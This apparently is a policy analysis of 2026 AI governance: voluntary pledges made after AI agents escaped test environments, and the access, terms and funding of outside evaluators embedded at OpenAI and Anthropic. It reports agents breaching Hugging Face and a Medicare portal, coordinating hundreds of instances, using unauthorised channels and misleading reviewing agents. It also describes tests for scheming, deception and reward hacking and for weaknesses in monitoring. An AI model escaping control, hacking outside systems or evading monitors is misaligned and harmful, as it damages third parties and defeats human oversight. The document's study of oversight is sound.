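Platforms have some reason not to label all AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which posts with AI labels attracted less engagement, so a platform that labels thoroughly may lose some of its users' attention while the public benefits. A wrong label can also harm an honest photographer, and *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found that only Pinterest and Vimeo offered a way to appeal against one. However, some experiments suggest that partial labelling leads people to trust misleading AI content more when it has no label.

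EU law now requires some of those who make or share AI content to label it. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required developers of generative tools to put machine-readable marks on what their tools produce, with four extra months for tools already on the market. Professional users who publish realistic fakes must disclose that they are artificial, but people posting in a personal capacity are exempt. The Digital Services Act only lists prominent labels among the measures large platforms could take against serious risks to society.

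## The White House Accord and the Paris Call of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents, which are models that use software and carry out long tasks on their own, had got out of the environments where companies were testing them. Some had entered other organisations' computer systems. Two joint pledges followed, the White House Accord on 29 September and the Paris Call six weeks later.

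### What happened, and who knew

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the breach set off a wave of similar admissions. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from employees months before the models began hacking outside systems. The warnings apparently went no further than those executives.

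The Australian case has the clearest dates. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). For at least two months, officials had no reason to look for damage. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A delay like this can mean that the developer didn't report the breach or that it hadn't noticed it, and only its internal records would show which.

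Anthropic had reported four cases by the end of September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in each case, Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed another organisation's systems without authorisation. Meta disclosed its own testing incident in early August.

Responsibility was sometimes divided. ITPro has also reported that a testing firm, Irregular, was the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, an evaluator's mistake let a developer's model out. The developer could blame the test environment, and the tester could reply that a well-behaved model would have stayed inside even a badly built environment. This is Thompson's problem of many hands again, except that those harmed, such as Hugging Face and the Australian government in the case of OpenAI's tests, had no part in the work.

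Courts may end up dividing the blame. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions, since developers and governments have not agreed on what counts as an incident. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a separate class action over the breach. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI broke a California law against computer intrusion and cannot defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own.

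### Four layers of control

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. "Super intelligence" is the term that President Trump ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" on the same day. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models promises four layers of "controls and audits":

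1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
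4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

Suppose an agent in a test tries to reach an outside server. The first layer should detect and stop this. The second should already have checked whether the detection works. The auditor, who does not answer to the managers who built the system, repeats that check, and the board committee reads both sets of findings and asks whether anyone has fixed the fault. If the layers had worked at OpenAI, the employees' warnings might have reached the board committee, which could have ordered a delay.

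The arrangement borrows from other industries. National Law Review points out that banks and public companies routinely use independent testing so that managers are not the only judges of their own controls. But a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against published accounting rules and gives an opinion that shareholders can read. The Accord's auditors have no common rules to apply, and they report to the board. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the results, although the signers say the layers will give the public confidence.

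The Accord is also narrower than the White House commitments of 2023. In 2023 the companies promised to publish reports on their models, reward outsiders who found flaws and work toward sharing information about risks with governments. The 2026 promises are almost entirely about how a company supervises itself. They are more precise, since a company either has a board committee on AI safety or does not, but a company could keep all of them without telling Australia about a breach of Medicare.

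The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices as models improve. These meetings are the only joint work in the Accord, and the signers did not say who would organise them, how often they would happen or whether a company would have to adopt what the others agreed. Trump also signed, but the government has no duties under the Accord.

### Who wrote it and who signed

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea for the White House Accord. Citing Semafor and Politico, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) traces it to his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support for it among the guests at a White House lunch. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and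 administration officials helped shape the text.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Their competitors had written the terms, and all six were able to agree to them within about a week, which is fast for an industry that disagrees so much about safety. Agreeing that quickly meant the text contained little that any of the six would have refused.

Several guests did not sign the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Amazon and Microsoft matter most here because they develop models and also sell other developers' models through their cloud services, so they are among the largest deployers in the world. Both had signed the 2023 commitments and published safety frameworks under the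 Seoul pledge.

### Dates for some of the promises

For nine weeks the Accord had no timetable. On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the signers and agreed on one, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House listed SpaceX where the Accord had listed xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

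These dates make the Accord easier to check. Anyone can see whether a company has announced a roadmap by the end of the year, much as they could see whether the Seoul signers had published their frameworks. But outsiders will know that a company has hired an auditor only if the company announces it. OpenAI has already linked its agreements with four outside evaluators, which the next section covers, to its promises under the Accord.

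The order of the steps is odd, however. The auditors arrive up to a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. The board committee may first meet before any auditor has reported, because the companies have set no deadline for the audits. The standards are "internal", so each of the six companies can set its own minimum, as the Seoul signers did with their thresholds. A company could therefore meet every date with a weak standard and an auditor who has barely started.

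In the September Accord, the companies promised to "partner with" an auditor, which could have meant almost any arrangement. By agreeing in December to "hire" one, each company also accepted that it would engage its own. A later section discusses what happens when evaluators depend on developers for their income.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, reports that the meeting continued talks that governments and AI companies held at the G7 summit in Évian in June.

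The list of signers depends on which government published it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society organisations. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch foreign ministry published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI and the civil society organisations. The Call remains open to new signers, which may explain the extra states but not the absence of Sakana AI. Signers of the Dutch version also call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", while the Canadian version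 omits verification.

Hugging Face signed alongside OpenAI, whose agents had broken into its systems. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Accord and the Call. Google, Meta and China did not sign the Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States did not sign it either, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The signers made three groups of promises.

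**A common framework for evaluation.** Policymakers, researchers and developers will establish shared technical standards, tools and methods for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They give priority to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that escape human control. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository, which could also hold testing protocols. An existing network of government testing bodies is to help make results comparable between countries.

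A repository like this would fill a gap, since each developer now uses its own tests and thresholds. Results in one format would be easier to compare if the tests were also the same. But someone has to define the format, host the repository and check the entries. Anyone could use the repository, and the Call has no rule about who does this work or pays for it, so each signer has a reason to free-ride.

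The Call assigns responsibility according to role. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They will support tests by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company continue as before. They also promise to work on a governance structure with "adequate resources". This is the Call's closest reference to funding, and as at Seoul, each company decides what is adequate.

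Signatory governments "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. They also commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns without retaliation. Such channels would have given the OpenAI employees who warned about their models before the breach somewhere to go after their executives ignored them. But those employees worked mainly in the United States, whose government did not sign.

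In the Call's firmest sentence, the signers promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This promise overlaps with existing law in the European Union, and it requires nothing yet in countries whose authorities have set no standards.

**Alerts about incidents.** The signers commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but only in general terms and with no deadline for warnings. They "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information on serious incidents. They will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation "would help".

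Agreeing on a definition of an incident may be the most useful of these tasks, and it costs little. Until developers and governments do, OpenAI can count 19 incidents where California counts 80, and nobody can tell from either number whether things are getting better.

### The two texts side by side

| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Monitor models, check the monitoring, engage an auditor, set up a board committee, meet on standards | Disclose capabilities and known risks, support outside tests where appropriate, build shutdown mechanisms, share information on incidents |
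| Evaluators | Assess whether a developer's controls work and report to its board | Researchers help to build the common framework; independent evaluators test models |
| Deployers | No duties for firms that only deploy other companies' models | No specific duties; a general principle of responsibility according to role |
| Governments | No duties | Clarify liability, protect whistleblowers, help to build the framework and the alerts |
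| Money | No common fund; since December, each company hires its own auditor | No common fund; developers work toward "adequate resources" for their own governance |
| Deadlines | None in the text; December's dates run to 31 January 2027, with none for finishing an audit | None |
| Risk limits | None | None |
| Penalties | None | None |

Neither pledge requires deployers to report what they see to the developer when an agent goes wrong. This gap is surprising, since many of the agents that could cause trouble run inside other firms' products. A software company that connects an agent to its customers' files decides what the agent can access and is the first to see when it goes wrong.

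The Medicare breach is a fair test of both pledges. If the Accord had been in force in June, OpenAI's monitors might have caught the agent, and if they had not, its board should have been told. The Accord would not have entitled the Australian government to be told. Under the Paris Call, OpenAI would have recognised the value of telling governments promptly, but with no deadline. Australia appears on neither list of signers. California's SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. If the breach counted as one, OpenAI would have had to report it to the California authorities rather than to the Australian government.

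The two pledges would be stronger together, because a developer that detects an intrusion quickly (the Accord's first layer) and then tells the victim (the Paris Call's alerts) would shorten both the delay before detection and the delay before the victim finds out. OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed both, have promised roughly this. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have promised only quick detection, and Microsoft has promised only the alerts.

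### The case for voluntary steps and the case against

Zuckerberg defended the Accord as a first step that the whole industry could agree to. "The idea isn't that this is the only thing that we will ever do", he told reporters, according to Stan. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" and commits the companies to act whether or not that happens. Amodei, who has argued for slowing down frontier development, also called the Accord only "a start". But David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu read as treating the job as done. The signing has not settled whether the Accord replaces a law or prepares the way for one.

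The signers and their supporters also have a practical argument. Congress is at an impasse on AI, and Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the House's own earlier report on AI policy. Laws that prescribe technical safeguards could become outdated just as fast, as National Law Review notes, while companies can revise their own standards in weeks. Trump added that the models are so complex that outsiders find it very hard to get into them. This is a good reason to give evaluators more access but does little to justify leaving developers to police themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the Accord "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

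Huang argued on commercial grounds that safety and innovation do not conflict, because safety is how companies earn trust. That holds for harm to customers, who can take their business elsewhere. It holds much less well for Hugging Face and Medicare, which weren't buying an AI model when OpenAI's agents got into their systems. Such a breach hurts OpenAI only through bad publicity, the courts or regulators. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center similarly told NPR, in remarks Duball quotes, that Americans suffer the consequences when developers in a race make unsafe decisions. He called for legal liability and regulation.

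People who liked the contents of the Paris Call still objected that it had no means of enforcement. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that it lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that he had nothing against anything in the statement, but that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before."

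The record of earlier pledges is a little better than that. Some Seoul signers probably published safety frameworks because they had promised a specific document by a specific date. The Paris signers set no date for the common framework, the repository or the alerts, so none of them can be called late. The Accord is now ahead of the Call on this point because of the December timetable. CeSIA's objection is hardest to answer on risk limits. A repository can show that one model is ten times as good at hacking as another, but no signer has promised to hold back a model at any particular level.

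Governments can also have mixed motives. Shortly before Canada signed, its prime minister announced a $1.6 billion federal investment in Cohere, which also signed. That may well be sensible industrial policy, but a government with that much money in a developer has a reason not to press it hard. The investment also shows that money is available, and a small fraction of that sum would pay for staff to run the repository.

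Penalties may still come from outside the pledges. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Private plaintiffs can sue regardless of which agencies the president names, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A plaintiff who can show that a company missed its promised 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor will have an easier argument than one who has to prove that its safety work was inadequate.

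## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Two signers of the White House Accord had already promised closer outside scrutiny than the Accord requires. On 12 September 2026, seventeen days before the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which models improve. The first step of his plan was to embed outside evaluators in AI companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI the same day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access".

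An embedded evaluator sends its staff to work at a developer, where they can use internal systems. This access matters because some dangerous behaviour never appears in the public product. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's internal tests, most of them on a model the company had not released.

Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators, but nobody had agreed on what employee-like access would include. On 18 September more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, proposed a definition in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which have since made agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic, also signed, so the letter partly reflects what evaluators want for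 themselves. The Accord calls for less, since an auditor might assess a company's controls largely from the auditor's own office.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR had already worked inside OpenAI that summer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, describe their review of the Hugging Face breach.

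On 29 July the evaluators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to answer, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they did. OpenAI added one of the questions and chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both matters were out of scope. The scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat.

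OpenAI originally allowed two days on site. It supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers pointed out gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search.

The extra data changed the researchers' understanding of events. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a term the agents often used, meant a stage in a project. It was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. A report written after the first two days would presumably have included this mistake. With all the data, the researchers estimated that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

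The researchers interviewed nine OpenAI employees in some depth. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from an outline of its scope and terms. The researchers wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

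From 21 July to 11 August, in a second exercise that overlapped with the first, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, which was much deeper than in the Hugging Face review. But the public learned less, because OpenAI received a 61-page report while the evaluators published only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

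### METR, SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic

In mid-October Reuters reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear has some basis. METR says attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

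*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that Anthropic had become more open in the talks by the time it announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

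Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries about sharing the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but says it generally tries to share such details when they really matter. The six work apart from the rest of METR, so that colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six's findings.

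METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Anthropic compares this arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which cannot choose its examiners or end their stay, Anthropic picked METR and could presumably stop renewing the arrangement.

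METR is the only evaluator with the highest of three levels of access to Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Evaluators at the middle level will receive more information than SecureBio and publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.

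Anthropic is also in the early stages of working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks of whether models behave as intended. It has also held talks with Hugging Face, whose staff have experienced the effects of an escaped agent.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire on 16 November. It offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needed.

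Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. They will test four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

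Apollo will publish one report on what training rewards and another on tests, internal use and detection.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can report the gap if the logs show it. If they don't and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

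Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the four agreements. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task. They can work with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

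METR plans two assessments. In the first, on alignment, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. However, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR has a preliminary agreement for the second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring systems.

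Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it computes. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour. They will publish some findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

| Evaluator | Access | Contact with staff | Possible redactions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Staff may talk freely outside a few closed subjects | Narrow categories fixed in advance | No veto |
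| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | More limited than METR's | Anthropic approves the whole text | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, saved stages of training, training data, monitoring records | People OpenAI has selected, others after involving OpenAI | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports |
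| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Intellectual property and other non-public information | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples from one training run and its monitoring records | Under arrangements still undefined in OpenAI's announcement | Confidential information | Findings after redaction |
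| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information | Some findings |

### The open letter's five conditions

The letter's signers want evaluators to be independent, meaning that no frontier developer owns or governs them, they do no other significant business with the developer they evaluate, they keep full editorial control, and their pay never depends on their findings. METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI come close to meeting these conditions. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve each person Transluce sends.

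Goodfire is harder to call independent. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work. SecureBio lacks final control over what it publishes. Accenture's independence depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic. The developer also chose the evaluator in every case.

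The signers want several organisations embedded across the main areas of risk. OpenAI has four, but all are starting with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None is there to study, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic has SecureBio for that, but SecureBio has the least access of Anthropic's three evaluators. A developer with as many evaluators as OpenAI and access as deep as Anthropic's would do better than either.

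**Transparency.** Redactions should go through a time-limited process and protect only critical interests, such as customers' data or public safety, and evaluators should be able to speak directly to the developer's board. Anthropic's October terms for METR largely match this on redactions. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce covers any non-public information, a far wider category, and bars publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders have no other way to learn about those models, one of which carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

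Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee. The committee should find out if an internal-only model behaves dangerously, although the public will not.

The signers ask for protection from retaliation, including safeguards against lawsuits and funding that lasts even when findings are unflattering. Neither company seems to have announced either. An evaluator also has to worry that no developer will invite it back. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. These concerns affected their decisions while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. They had refused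 payment, so taking money out of the relationship doesn't remove the pressure.

The signers want evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees in comparable jobs, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. Anthropic comes close but withholds its models' architecture, which the exception doesn't cover because it is Anthropic's own secret. OpenAI falls well short. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

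### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews mattered because employees "help you find your blind spots". Outsiders are unlikely to request the right file if they don't know a problem exists.

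Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. Mowshowitz considers all four assessors good choices and is glad that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but he concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and broader access.

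OpenAI is right that no authority has set a standard, but the open letter had described one in some detail two months earlier. Even without a standard, it is clear that an employee can normally message a colleague without asking permission. The pilot could still grow into what Altman promised, but for now the critics have the stronger argument.

OpenAI may nevertheless be keeping the joint pledge. It said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, and did not mention Altman's promise. Signing the Accord gave OpenAI an easier promise to point to than the one its chief executive had made alone.

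### Three dismissals

On 9 October, between Altman's promise and the agreements, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

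The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. They also worried that OpenAI was retreating from embedded evaluation. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

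Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful for safety. Either way, an employee who has watched a colleague lose his job after dealing with METR will probably be careful about what he tells Apollo during an assessment. Rules stating in advance what staff may tell evaluators would protect both the staff and the company's secrets. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues, with a few closed subjects, is closer to such a rule than a list of approved names is.

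### Why access is not enough

The Hugging Face review shows how much work remains after a developer gives outsiders access to its files. The researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis.

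Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", and that they made some errors that took time to catch and probably others that nobody caught. Wijk told reporters that the software was very gullible and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A human reader might also believe a plausible agent, but would be less likely to make the same mistake hundreds of times.

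Longer stays help, but staff numbers still limit what evaluators can examine. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and predicted that METR's six would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. That is a good reason not to draw conclusions from the evaluators' silence on a subject.

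METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report since the October announcement. The first, on 20 October, covered the risk that models misbehave when the stakes are high. The second, on 5 November, covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It shows both the benefits and the limits of access.

Anthropic had set a threshold at which its AI would compress two years of progress into one. In August it said that its models had not reached this point, and METR spent 11 weeks checking the claim with access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra, who had not worked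 on the review, wrote that Anthropic seemed to her to have already crossed the threshold. An outsider could not have challenged the company's claim this firmly by testing its public models.

But readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, while Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, but it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

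Anthropic could redact anything non-public from this review, although three weeks before the report came out it had announced terms that limited redactions to narrow categories. The work had begun in August, so an earlier agreement may explain the difference. The next reports will show whether Anthropic keeps to the October terms when the findings are commercially sensitive.

Anthropic said the cuts removed confidential information that could help other AI developers. The free-riding problem applies here too, and each frontier developer would lose less by disclosing if a rule made all of them disclose the same kinds of evidence.

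Some evidence is hard to interpret even unredacted. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit the evidence together, and METR's view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate came from interviews and informal Slack polls, and METR treats such estimates with caution. People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without help.

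Evaluators also need to return after the developer responds to their findings. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses they found in its monitoring systems, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Another visit would let them do so, if OpenAI agreed to one and the evaluators had staff available.

### The other signers

The December timetable also gives Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI until 31 December to hire an outside auditor. Google and Meta have some experience with METR from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which they, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided what non-public information could appear in the public report. The pilot was useful practice,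 but much of the work was model testing, and the companies kept more control over publication than Anthropic's new promise allows.

If all four want the same kind of evaluators, they will be competing for very few people. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the six people inside Anthropic are walled off from their colleagues, so METR cannot simply move them between companies.

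## Who pays the evaluators

The pledges that call for outside evaluators do not fund them. Evaluators depend on donations, fees, free computing, investors' capital and government contracts, and each of these gives someone a way to influence what they study or how bluntly they report it.

### Philanthropy

METR has had the most success raising money from donors. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, for work such as risk assessments, incident investigations and studies of monitoring systems. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026).

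The two figures are not quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) announced about $17 million from a single funding initiative, more than METR's total contributions that year. Spread over three years, the $71 million would give METR about $24 million a year, still well above its 2024 income.

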